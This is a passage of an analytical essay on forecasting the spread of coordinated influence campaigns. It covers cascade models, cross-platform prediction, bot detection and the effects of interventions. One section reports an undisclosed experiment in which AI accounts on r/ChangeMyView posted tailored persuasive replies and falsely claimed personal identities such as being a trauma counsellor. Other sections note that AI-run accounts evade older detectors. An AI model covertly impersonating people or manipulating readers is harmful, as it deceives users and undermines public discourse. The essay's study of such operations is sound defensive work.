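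Even perfect grouping by narrative would mix the campaign's posts with those of ordinary people, some of whom were posting about the narrative before the operator started posting. Counting only posts from the operator's accounts leaves out people who repeat the claim in their own words, and it requires knowing which accounts those are. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (2025) argues that group behaviour, including the timing of similar actions, identifies operations better than the behaviour of single accounts.

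### One post can supply most of the total

Suppose a campaign publishes 1,000 posts, of which 999 get five reshares each and one gets 20,000. The total is 24,995 reshares, and 80% of them come from that one post.

An analyst who samples 100 of the posts has a 90% chance of missing the large one. If the sample misses it, scaling up gives an estimate of 5,000. If the sample includes it, the estimate is about 205,000. Over many samples the estimates average out to the correct total, but each one is far from it.

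Even with a forecast for every post, an error on the large post can make the campaign total very wrong. The best half-hour forecasts are typically off by a factor of about three. If the forecast for the large post is three times too high, the total comes out at about 65,000, and if it is three times too low, the total is about 11,700. Tripling the forecasts for the other 999 posts would add only 10,000.

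Real cascades are less extreme than this example but have the same tendency. If their sizes follow the pattern that Cheng and colleagues found on Facebook, cascades of 100 to 1,000 reshares are ten times as common as cascades of 1,000 to 10,000, but the two groups produce about the same total number of reshares. A campaign's total therefore still depends on whether it has produced one of the rare large cascades.

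For many purposes, a better forecast is the probability that at least one post will break out. If each of 1,000 posts independently has a 0.1% chance of passing 10,000 reshares, the chance that at least one does is 63%. Mass production helps most when posts are independent like this, because each extra version adds a chance of breaking out without reducing the others' chances. But if the versions compete for the same followers' attention, making ten times as many may cut each one's chance to a tenth.

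Forecast errors also tend to cancel in a sum only when they are independent, and a campaign's narratives may gain and lose reach together. Tschofenig and colleagues found that immediately after users first endorsed one COVID-19 conspiracy theory, they endorsed another at nearly 20 times the rate of users who had endorsed none, and their rate stayed elevated for about 17 days. Part of this may reflect the kind of person who endorses such theories, but the researchers' simulations reproduced the full pattern only when each endorsement made similar theories more acceptable to the user.

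Either explanation would make the forecast errors correlated. For ten equally large narratives, each with a forecast error of 50%, the total would have an error of about 16% if the errors were independent and 37% if the correlation between them were 0.5.

### Ten audiences of 1,000

Ten posts with 1,000 viewers each reach 10,000 people if no one sees more than one post, but only 1,000 if the same people see all ten. The total view count is 10,000 in both cases.

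The table shows what to expect if each post reaches 1,000 people at random within a community.

| Size of community | Expected number of people reached |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2,000 | 1,998 |
| 5,000 | 4,463 |
| 20,000 | 8,025 |
| 1,000,000 | 9,955 |

Real audiences probably overlap more than this, because some people see far more of a campaign than others, as Eady and colleagues found for the Russian accounts. An operator can reduce the overlap by aiming versions at different groups, and language models make this easier by translating an argument or adjusting its tone for each group. Ten versions in ten languages might reach close to 10,000 people.

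Calculating the exact number of people reached from the audience sizes of individual posts also requires the overlap for every combination of posts, not only for each pair. Ten posts have 1,013 combinations of two or more. A platform can avoid this calculation by listing every account that saw any of the posts and counting each account once, but outsiders don't have that list.

### The operator's timetable

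A campaign forecast also has to cover posts that don't exist yet. Suppose the operator publishes 20 versions a day and each gets ten reshares. Over the next ten days, the campaign will gain about 2,000 reshares from new posts if the operator continues at that pace, 4,000 if they double it and none if they stop. Early reshares contain little information about which will happen, because the decision may depend on a budget, an election date or an account ban.

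Forecasters can apply a Hawkes model to the posts themselves, so that each new post about a claim raises the rate of further posts. This makes sense when people write posts because they have read others. When an operator writes them on a schedule, the model wrongly counts the steady output as contagion, as it does with scheduled reshares.

*IO Factory* argues that language models are turning influence operations from occasional bursts of propaganda into persistent systems. The reach of a steady operation would be easier to extrapolate, but the forecast would be accurate because the operator kept posting, and it would be weak evidence of public interest. The operator's activity and public interest are harder to separate if the operator makes more of whatever succeeds, because new posts then depend partly on the audience's response.

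### Forecasting an opinion 28 days ahead

For IC-Mamba's opinion-level forecasts, Tian and colleagues add up the engagement with all posts that express an opinion. The model has two tiers:

- **Posts.** The first tier reads each post's text, account information and engagement so far, and summarises them as a set of numbers.
- **Opinions.** The second tier takes these summaries in the order in which the posts appeared, together with the time between one post and the next. It learns how quickly new posts arrive as well as how much engagement they get.

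This design deals with two of the difficulties above by combining evidence from many small posts and allowing for future posts. It doesn't count distinct people, so overlapping audiences remain a problem.

Tian and colleagues use "Climate change is a UN hoax", one of 24 opinions about climate change in their collection, as an example. They plot forecasts over 28 days at five-minute intervals, starting from seven or ten days of data. The uncertainty bands are narrower with ten days.

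The example shows that the system can produce such forecasts, but not how accurate they are 28 days ahead. Tian and colleagues give no error score for opinions, and the F1 scores in the paper's abstract measure how well the model sorts posts into opinions. The model also keeps taking in new engagement data during the 28 days, so a prediction for the last day can draw on almost four weeks of data. The uncertainty bands come from the spread of the model's earlier predictions for the same moment. Narrow bands therefore mean that these predictions have stopped changing, but the predictions could still be consistently wrong.

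A proper test would use only the first seven days of data to forecast the total by day 28 for every opinion in the collection, then compare the errors with those of a simple rule such as multiplying the first week's total by four. It would also need to include opinions that an operator was actively promoting. Many people sincerely believe that climate change is a hoax, and their posts may arrive more regularly than a campaign's.

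### Predicting a jump between platforms

Gerard and colleagues, at the University of Southern California, asked whether a narrative would cross from one platform to another, using 5.73 million posts by 991,000 users from April to November 2024, a period that included the US presidential election. They counted a narrative as having crossed if it appeared on the first platform at least 48 hours earlier and then reached ten posts on the second. Of 10,679 narratives, 2,943 crossed.

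The system links users who tend to discuss the same narratives, even if they use different platforms and have never interacted. For a user on X, for example, it counts how many linked users on Telegram have posted about a narrative in the past seven days, and how many linked users there are in all. A machine-learning classifier uses these counts to make a prediction. The best version also uses how often narratives have previously crossed between each pair of platforms.

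| Forecast horizon | Cases that crossed | AUC | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 13.4% | 0.94 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| 7 days | 16.1% | 0.94 | 0.63 | 0.72 |
| 14 days | 18.4% | 0.92 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

AUC is the probability that the model scores a random case that crossed higher than a random case that didn't. Ballon calls the 94% AUC "accuracy", which is a different measure. A model that always predicted no crossing would be 84% accurate at seven days. Precision is the share of alerts that are correct, and here about one alert in three is false. The precision and F1 imply that the seven-day model catches roughly 84% of crossings.

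The paper's claim that analysts who review the top 5% of predictions would find 40% of the crossings doesn't fit its other numbers. Since 16.1% of cases cross, the top 5% could contain at most 31% of the crossings, even if every case in it crossed. At the 60% precision the paper reports for that group, it would contain about 19%.

Hawkes and independent cascade models scored an AUC of only 0.55 to 0.58 on the same task, barely above the 0.5 expected from random guessing. This is weak evidence against them, because Gerard and colleagues used fixed parameters instead of fitting the models to the prediction task. Their independent cascade model gave each link within a platform a 30% chance of passing on a narrative, whereas reshare probabilities on Twitter are commonly a fraction of a per cent. A rule that used only past crossing rates between platforms reached an AUC of 0.79 at seven days.

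The system's best-known success is its prediction about the false rumour that Haitian immigrants in Springfield, Ohio, were eating pets. Run on past data, the system flagged the story on Telegram on September 2, 2024, and predicted that it would appear on X within three days. The claim was circulating on X by September 5 and had more than 9,000 posts on September 7. The system predicted only that the story would reach ten posts, so its forecast gave no indication of that growth. The paper's other named cases are also correct predictions of stories that became prominent, so they don't show how many equally confident alerts were wrong.

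Gerard and colleagues say their predictions reflect correlation, not cause. Linked users may share interests, follow the same news or work for the same operator, and the data don't show which of these explains a link. An operator who releases a claim on Telegram and schedules it for X three days later will produce a crossing even if the public has no interest in the claim, and the system may predict that crossing well. If the operator releases the claim on both platforms at once, as Matryoshka does, it doesn't count as a crossing under the 48-hour rule.

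### Influence through replies

AI agents can also spread a claim by joining conversations, and reshare counts don't measure this. People already reading a thread can see a reply without anyone resharing it.

In an undisclosed experiment, researchers from the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. *How Far Did They Go?* (Jaidka and Ahmed, 2026) analysed 1,532 comments that 33 of the accounts posted in 1,515 threads between November 2024 and March 2025. For each thread, language models wrote 16 candidate replies, another model chose the best, and the system posted it after a random delay. Some replies drew on the user's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which a model had inferred from earlier posts. In 43% of comments, the AI claimed a personal identity or experience, such as being a trauma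 counsellor.

Users of the forum award a "delta" to a comment that changes their mind, and publicly reported totals ranged from 6 to 12 per account. The deltas are evidence of some persuasion, but Jaidka and Ahmed studied only the text of the comments, so their analysis can't show how persuasive the accounts were compared with people. The accounts posted about one comment per thread, which left nothing resembling a cascade. If 200 people read each comment, the experiment produced about 306,000 exposures, but a forecast based on reshares would have been zero.

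Political operators use replies too. *Coordinated Reply Attacks in Influence Operations*, by Pote, Elmas and colleagues, describes how groups of Twitter accounts reply to chosen people to support them, harass them or influence their followers. Such efforts can draw almost no visible response, as High Five's comments did, though OpenAI's counts don't show how many people read those comments.

IC-Mamba includes comments in its engagement totals, so replies from a campaign's own accounts would inflate its forecasts for the campaign's posts. In an operation that OpenAI named Sneer Review, one account typically posted a comment and others in the network replied to it, apparently to make the discussion look organic. When the operator replies under someone else's post, the comment counts toward that post's total instead. To measure the reply's own reach, a forecaster would need to know how many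 people read that part of the thread after the reply appeared.

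## Can the models be corrected for coordinated amplification?

Forecasters can correct the models if they can identify most of the coordinated accounts while a post is still spreading. In the worked example, even a mediocre detector removes most of the error. Researchers have used retweet timing alone to separate state-backed accounts from ordinary ones very accurately. However, they had long account histories, and their data ended in 2020, before operators could have AI agents run the accounts.

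Even perfect labels of coordinated activity don't show what the operator will do next. A corrected forecast therefore needs separate figures for the different actions the operator and the platform might take.

### Separating the two groups

The correction treats coordinated reshares as an outside input and estimates infectiousness from organic reshares alone. Jiang and Porter (2023), in *Quantifying the Influence of User Behaviors on the Dissemination of Fake News*, use a Hawkes model whose outside, or "immigrant", rate can change over time. In their model the immigrants are the first posts of a false story. Here they also include the operator's scheduled reshares:

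Organic rate = *p* × [*h*₀*φ*(*t* − *t*₀) + *h*₁*φ*(*t* − *t*₁) + …]

Coordinated rate = *s*(*t*)

As in SEISMIC, *p* is the infectiousness and *φ* is the memory kernel. Each *h* is the number of people who first see the post through one account. The organic rate includes the audiences of coordinated accounts, because people who see the post through those accounts may still choose to reshare it. The operator's schedule, *s*(*t*), does not depend on the post's appeal.

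Write *O* for the organic reshares so far, *B* for the coordinated ones, *H* for all human exposures and *H*ₑ for those that have had time to take effect. The estimate of infectiousness becomes

*p* = *O* / *H*ₑ

If the operator will add *S* more reshares, each reaching *h* people, the forecast is

Final count = *O* + *B* + *S* + *p*(*H* − *H*ₑ + *Sh*) / (1 − *pn*\*)

where *n*\* is now the average number of human followers of an organic resharer. Leaving out *B* and *S* gives the number of organic reshares, which is a better measure of the public's response.

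In the standard example with 60 scheduled reshares, suppose the operator stops after the first hour and none of the bots' followers are people. The 100 organic reshares and 20,000 effective human exposures again give an infectiousness of 0.5%, so the corrected forecast is the original 300 organic reshares plus the 60 scheduled ones, or 360, compared with 876 uncorrected. If all 1,200 of the bots' followers were people, the corrected forecast would be slightly lower, at 354, because the same 100 organic reshares would have come from a larger audience.

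Bot detectors make mistakes. Suppose one finds 80% of the bots and wrongly removes 5% of the people. It leaves 12 bots and 95 people, so the model treats 107 reshares as organic. With effective exposures held at 20,000, infectiousness is 0.535% and the forecast is 390. The two kinds of mistake partly cancel, since the missed bots alone would raise the forecast to about 415 and the wrongly removed people alone would lower it to 341.

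| Bots found | People wrongly removed | Reshares counted as organic | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 100 | 360 |
| 80% | 5% | 107 | 390 |
| 60% | 5% | 119 | 454 |
| 40% | 5% | 131 | 540 |

On a post with no bots, the same detector would lower the forecast from 300 to 281, so running it on every post would do little harm.

A forecaster who knows the detector's error rates can also estimate the number of bots without knowing which accounts they are. The detector flags 48 bots and five people, or 53 accounts out of 160. If *b* of the 160 are bots, it should flag 0.8*b* + 0.05(160 − *b*), and setting this equal to 53 gives *b* = 60. The forecast is then 360 again. In practice, the number of flagged accounts would vary by chance, and error rates measured on old campaigns may not apply to a new one.

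The correction keeps any organic reshares that the bots caused, for example by making the post look popular. But if that impression fades when the bots stop, infectiousness will fall and the forecast will be too high. The formula also assumes that the operator ignores the audience's response. If the operator boosts posts that are already doing well, the bots' schedule depends on organic reshares, so the model needs another term for the effect of people on bots.

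### Where the labels come from

The most reliable labels come from platforms' own investigations, but these usually arrive after a campaign has ended, and platforms rarely explain how they identified the accounts. Suspensions are easier to observe. In *Hawkes Process for Understanding the Influence of Pathogenic Social Media Accounts*, Alvari and Shakarian (2019) studied Arabic tweets related to the Islamic State and labelled 64,484 suspended accounts as malicious and 536,609 active ones as normal. They report that Twitter mostly suspended such accounts manually after users reported them, so malicious accounts that nobody reported would count as normal.

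Researchers can also look for accounts that behave too much alike. Cinelli, Cresci and colleagues (2025), in *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter*, did this with tweets from the month before the 2019 UK general election:

1. They listed the tweets that each account had retweeted and gave less weight to popular ones, since many unconnected people retweet those.
2. They calculated how similar each pair of accounts' lists were.
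3. They kept the most similar 1% of pairs and labelled the accounts in them as coordinated.

This method identified 1,192 of 205,277 retweeters, or 0.6%. On average, these accounts retweeted sooner than others, were closer to the original tweet in the cascade and drew in slightly more users. If the same is true of other campaigns, the labels matter most in the first minutes.

The threshold is a weakness because every dataset has a most similar 1%, even when there is no operator. The label also covers behaviour that isn't deceptive. Cinelli and colleagues point out that online fans and grassroots activists coordinate too, and that earlier studies found little or no correlation between coordination and automation.

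Fans and activists are a difficult case. Suppose 40 of the 100 organic resharers in the example without bots are loyal party supporters, and a detector removes them all. The forecast then falls from 300 to 186. If later viewers include as many supporters, 300 was right. If the supporters all reshared in the first hour and the remaining audience is less interested, the lower forecast may be closer, even though the 40 reshares were sincere.

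### Telling accounts apart by timing

Timing can reveal that an account belongs to an influence operation even when its posts look ordinary. Kong and colleagues tested this with Interval-censored Transformer Hawkes, their neural model for incomplete retweet records. They used it to predict whether an account belonged to a Russian, Iranian or Saudi operation or to an ordinary user, based on the timing of all the retweet cascades the account took part in and none of the text.

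The model achieved a macro-F1 of 0.987, compared with 0.968 for an older model on the same task. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for the four groups, and it counts each group equally, so poor results on a small group lower the score as much as poor results on a large one.

Because Twitter's release of the operations' tweets left out ordinary users, Kong and colleagues built the comparison group from an archive containing about 1% of all tweets:

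1. They collected the identifiers of tweets that the removed accounts had posted or retweeted.
2. They searched the archive for the retweet cascades of those tweets.
3. They treated participants whom Twitter had not removed as organic users.
4. They sampled 10,000 of these users so that their follower counts had the same distribution as those of the removed accounts.
5. They collected the retweet cascades in which these 10,000 users had taken part.

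Without the matching, the model might only have learned to separate large accounts from small ones. But the comparison group may include operators' accounts that Twitter missed. Twitter's release was also much more complete than the archive, so the model may have picked up on that difference.

The model also had far more data in this test than a young post or a new account would provide. The dataset has 32,486 accounts and 19.5 million cascades, about 600 per account. In a separate test on simulated data, the model still separated groups of cascades almost perfectly after the researchers deleted 90% of the events, but each group contained 500 cascades.

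Operators' accounts were also unusually common in the test, at about 69% of the total. If only 0.6% of accounts are coordinated, as in the UK data, a detector that catches 98.7% of them and wrongly flags 1.3% of the others will produce a list in which about 69% of accounts are not coordinated. That error rate would be unacceptable for suspending accounts, but removing 1.3% of organic reshares at random hardly changes a forecast.

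Timing can also show how much an account's posts influence others. In a separate analysis with their *Evently* software, Kong and colleagues used features such as cascade size and the gaps between retweets to group the 300 Twitter users who started the most cascades in one day of COVID-19 discussion. Most of the accounts that another tool rated as likely bots fell among the less influential users. Many real people are in that group too, so low influence is weak evidence that an account is coordinated.

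Because verified labels are scarce, researchers also simulate attacks. Muratore (2024), in *Marked Temporal Point Processes for simulating and capturing coordinated behaviour campaigns*, added a simulated attack to real tweets from the 2023 Finnish parliamentary election. Muratore also simulated whole datasets with Hawkes processes in which accounts trigger one another. Some groups mainly amplified their own members, and others interacted heavily with their targets. Such tests give exact error rates, but only for operators who behave as the simulation assumes.

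### Would detection work on AI-run accounts?

Kong and colleagues' data ran from November 2010 to August 2020, so their result is weak evidence about accounts run by language models. More recent studies give reasons to expect lower accuracy on such accounts. *TeleTwin* (2026), which describes a simulated version of Telegram for testing detectors, notes that most detection methods rely on identical links, repeated hashtags, copied text or closely synchronised posting. It also cites the BotSim study, in which detectors trained on older bots were less accurate on a simulated network run by language models.

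Checking posts for signs of AI writing is not a reliable way to detect coordination. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) cites evidence that people recognise AI-written text only 50% to 52% of the time, which is about chance, and that software is unreliable on short posts. In its simulations, each AI agent's messages looked organic, and the agents' influence was visible only in the overall distribution of opinions. *TeleTwin* adds that AI-text detectors judge messages one at a time, so they do not measure coordination. Honest users may also use AI to polish their posts.

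Operators can remove the most obvious similarities between their accounts by varying the wording and spreading out the activity. But to amplify a post, many of the accounts have to reshare it, and doing this repeatedly leaves a pattern of the same accounts resharing the same posts. Accounts that an operator uses once and discards leave much less of a pattern.

In the worked example, the forecast rises from 390 to 540 if the detector finds 40% of the bots instead of 80%. That is still closer to 360 than the uncorrected forecast of 876. But if the forecaster still assumed 80% detection when estimating the number of bots, the forecast would be about 550, so the adjustment for detector error would no longer help.

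### How much spread did the trolls cause?

A Hawkes model with several groups of accounts can estimate how much of one group's activity another group triggered. Each group has its own outside rate, and each pair of groups has a coefficient for how strongly posts in one raise the rate of posts in the other. After fitting the model, researchers can calculate, for each group, the probability that one of its earlier posts triggered a particular post.

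Zannettou, Caulfield and colleagues (2019), in *Characterizing the Use of Images in State-Sponsored Information Warfare Operations*, applied this to images posted by about 3,600 Internet Research Agency accounts. They looked for the same images in posts made between July 2016 and July 2017 on Twitter, Reddit, Gab and /pol/, 4chan's politics board. They fitted a separate model to each of the roughly 90,000 images that had appeared at least five times. They treated The_Donald, a Reddit forum for supporters of Donald Trump, as its own community.

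| Community | Share of image posts attributed to the Russian accounts |
|---|---|
| Gab | 2.3% |
| The_Donald | 1.8% |
| Rest of Reddit | 1.6% |
| Other Twitter users | 0.8% |
| /pol/ | 0.2% |

The models attributed about 11 further posts in these communities to every 100 images the Russian accounts posted. That comes to roughly 26,000 of the 2.9 million posts by others, or 0.9%. The rate was higher for political images, with about 24 further posts per 100 images about Democrats and 26 per 100 images about Republicans.

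Zannettou and colleagues stress that these are probabilities, since nobody can know exactly what triggered a post. Their data was also uneven, because they had Twitter's own release of the Russian accounts' tweets but only a 1% sample of everyone else's. The sample leaves out most of the tweets that the Russian accounts may have prompted, and most of the tweets by others that may have been the real source of later posts.

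The choice of groups matters too. Alvari and Shakarian fitted one Hawkes model to the suspended accounts and another to the normal ones, and in each they grouped tweets by the site they linked to, such as Facebook, YouTube or a news outlet. Among the suspended accounts, links to Facebook and alternative news outlets triggered the most further activity, while among normal users the sites hardly differed. Because neither model included both kinds of account, they could not measure how much the suspended accounts influenced normal users.

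In *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior*, Di Marco, Cinelli and colleagues (2026) also used the independent cascade model to assess coordinated accounts. They first returned to the 2019 UK election data and, for each of 4,116 cascades, counted the other users who had retweeted directly from a coordinated account. They then calculated the most users that the same number of coordinated accounts could have reached from the best possible positions. In large cascades with many coordinated accounts, the actual count was often about 10% of this maximum.

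They then studied retweet networks from state-backed operations that Twitter had confirmed. They compared simulated cascades started from the operators' accounts with cascades started from an equal number of accounts at the core of the network. The operators' accounts did better than the core accounts in most of the Iranian networks and in Ecuador's, but generally worse in those linked to Russia, China and Thailand.

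These simulations measure how well placed the accounts were, not how many people they persuaded to reshare. They gave each link a 30% chance of passing on a post, far above real reshare rates, although Di Marco and colleagues report consistent results with other values. They describe the method as "inherently post-hoc" because it needs data on the completed spread.

The same is true of the Hawkes attribution studies. They use events from the whole life of an image, and labels that became available only after Twitter exposed the accounts. They also report averages over many images, which are of little use for predicting whether the next one will spread. A forecast can use only the first part of a cascade and has to account for the operator's future actions.

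A common cause can also look like influence. Suppose a news story breaks at noon. An operator's accounts post an image about it at 12:02, and people who saw the story on television post the same image from 12:05. The model may attribute the later posts to the operator's accounts, even if none of those people saw the earlier posts. A constant outside rate does not solve this, because the news raises the rate for both groups.

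This error could easily arise with real campaigns. Zannettou and colleagues found that the Russian accounts' use of images peaked in the week before the far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, in August 2017, an event that many other people were discussing. Adding news coverage or search activity to the model helps only with the causes that these data capture. *C3T* (2026), which estimates how posts change the tone of the replies below them, lists unobserved beliefs, offline exposure, community membership and platform processes as causes that could still distort its results.

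### Forecasts for different decisions

A reviewer needs a separate forecast of reach for each course of action to see what difference an intervention would make, and the two-group formula can provide these. The table gives these forecasts for the example with 60 scheduled reshares, starting one hour after posting.

| What happens next | Final organic reshares | Coordinated reshares | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
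| The operator stops | 300 | 60 | 360 |
| The operator adds 60 reshares that reach nobody | 300 | 120 | 420 |
| The operator adds 60 reshares that each reach 100 people | 360 | 120 | 480 |
| The platform removes the post | 100 | 60 | 160 |
| A Community Note appears at once | 190–216 | 60 | 250–276 |
| A note appears after 80% of organic reshares | 267–275 | 60 | 327–335 |

The first two rows have the same public response, although the second shows 60 more reshares. If the platform removes the bots but leaves the post up, the count may drop by 60 as their reshares disappear, while the post still goes on to get the same 300 organic reshares.

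The Community Note rows use estimates from *Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online* (2025). The study used synthetic controls, comparing each post that received a note with a weighted mix of similar posts without notes. A note reduced later growth in reposts by 55.1% on right-leaning posts (an average of 393 fewer reposts) and 41.8% on left-leaning ones (198 fewer). Notes prevented about 300 reposts on posts with a single image or video and 137 on text-only posts. The study also suggests that a note can draw attention to a stale post.

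A forecaster should not apply these percentages directly to infectiousness, because lowering infectiousness also makes later generations of reshares smaller. In the example, halving infectiousness from 0.5% to 0.25% would cut the expected further organic reshares by two-thirds, from 200 to 67. A note would have to lower infectiousness by only about 26% to reduce further reshares by 41.8%, and by about 38% to reduce them by 55.1%.

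Other studies disagree about the size of the effect. *Community Fact-Checks Do Not Break Follower Loyalty* (2025) cites a 2022 study on the platform itself, in which showing a note reduced reposts by up to 34%. According to *Can Community Notes Replace Professional Fact-Checkers?* (2025), Chuai and colleagues first estimated that notes cut the spread of misleading posts by 61% on average, and later found no effect on engagement.

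Timing may explain some of the disagreement. If 80% of a post's engagement comes before the note, a 55% cut in what remains prevents only 11% of the total. A study of growth after the note would then find a large effect that a study of total engagement might barely detect.

The estimates also describe posts in general, and there is no reason to expect a note to deter bots. A forecaster should therefore apply the reduction only to organic reshares. If an operator keeps adding scheduled reshares after a note appears, a forecaster may conclude from the total count that the note failed, even though people have stopped sharing the post.

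### Learning the effects of interventions from past events

Newer models estimate from past events how an intervention changes the course of a discussion. *Estimating Online Influence Needs Causal Modeling! Counterfactual Analysis of Social Media Engagement* (Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) uses Google searches as a measure of outside attention and predicts how engagement would change if that attention were stronger, earlier or longer. For the least popular of three climate narratives, predicted engagement rose by 28.4% when the extra attention started a day earlier and by 66.7% when it lasted five days.

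The model also scores each account's influence. Among 492 Twitter users, these scores correlated with human judgements of influence at 0.57, compared with 0.49 for the number of followers. This gives the scores some support, but it does not show that the predictions about changed attention are right.

For coordinated campaigns, the most doubtful assumption is that outside attention affects engagement only through channels the model can observe. Tian and Rizoiu mention algorithmic amplification and coordinated activity as possible alternatives but judge them "minimal", partly because earlier models predicted well without them. However, Filimonov and Sornette's simulations showed that a model can predict well even when its account of the cause is wrong. Tian and Rizoiu also list hidden effects of algorithmic amplification among their study's limitations.

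*Counterfactual Public Opinion Projection for Intervention Decision-Making* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) models actions by authorities, media and platforms on Weibo. Its dataset contains 539 events, 120 of which included an intervention. The model uses the first 12 hours of an event to project the next 24 hours with and without a given action.

Authorities choose when to intervene, so events with and without an intervention are hard to compare. Suppose official announcements tend to come near the peak of attention, when it would fall by 50% in a day anyway, while attention to other events would fall by 20%. Even a useless announcement would then seem to reduce attention by 30 percentage points. Ren and colleagues tried to limit this bias by training the model to describe events in a way that conceals whether an intervention took place. The two groups were still partly distinguishable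 in a test, and the method can't correct for causes missing from the data.

The table shows the model's estimates. Attention is a weighted count of posts, reposts and comments, scaled from 0 to 1. Each estimate is the sum of the hourly differences over 24 hours.

| Intervention | Events | Change in attention | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account moderation | 8 | −0.52 | −0.92 to −0.05 |
| Media guidance | 29 | −0.47 | −0.71 to −0.21 |
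| Official announcement | 34 | +0.53 | −0.21 to +1.32 |
| Rumour rebuttal | 11 | +1.04 | +0.53 to +1.51 |

Rebuttals may draw attention to a rumour, or authorities may rebut the rumours that are about to grow. The intervals can't be used to tell which explanation is right, because they reflect only which events were in the sample. Most of these events were also in the model's training data.

The separate test set had only eight events with an intervention. When Ren and colleagues withheld information about the intervention from the model, its average squared error on those events rose only from 0.0297 to 0.0302. This information therefore barely improved the forecasts, which makes the estimated differences between interventions hard to trust. A platform could get stronger evidence by randomly splitting suspected posts into two halves, removing coordinated reshares an hour earlier in one half,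 and comparing how many organic reshares each half received.
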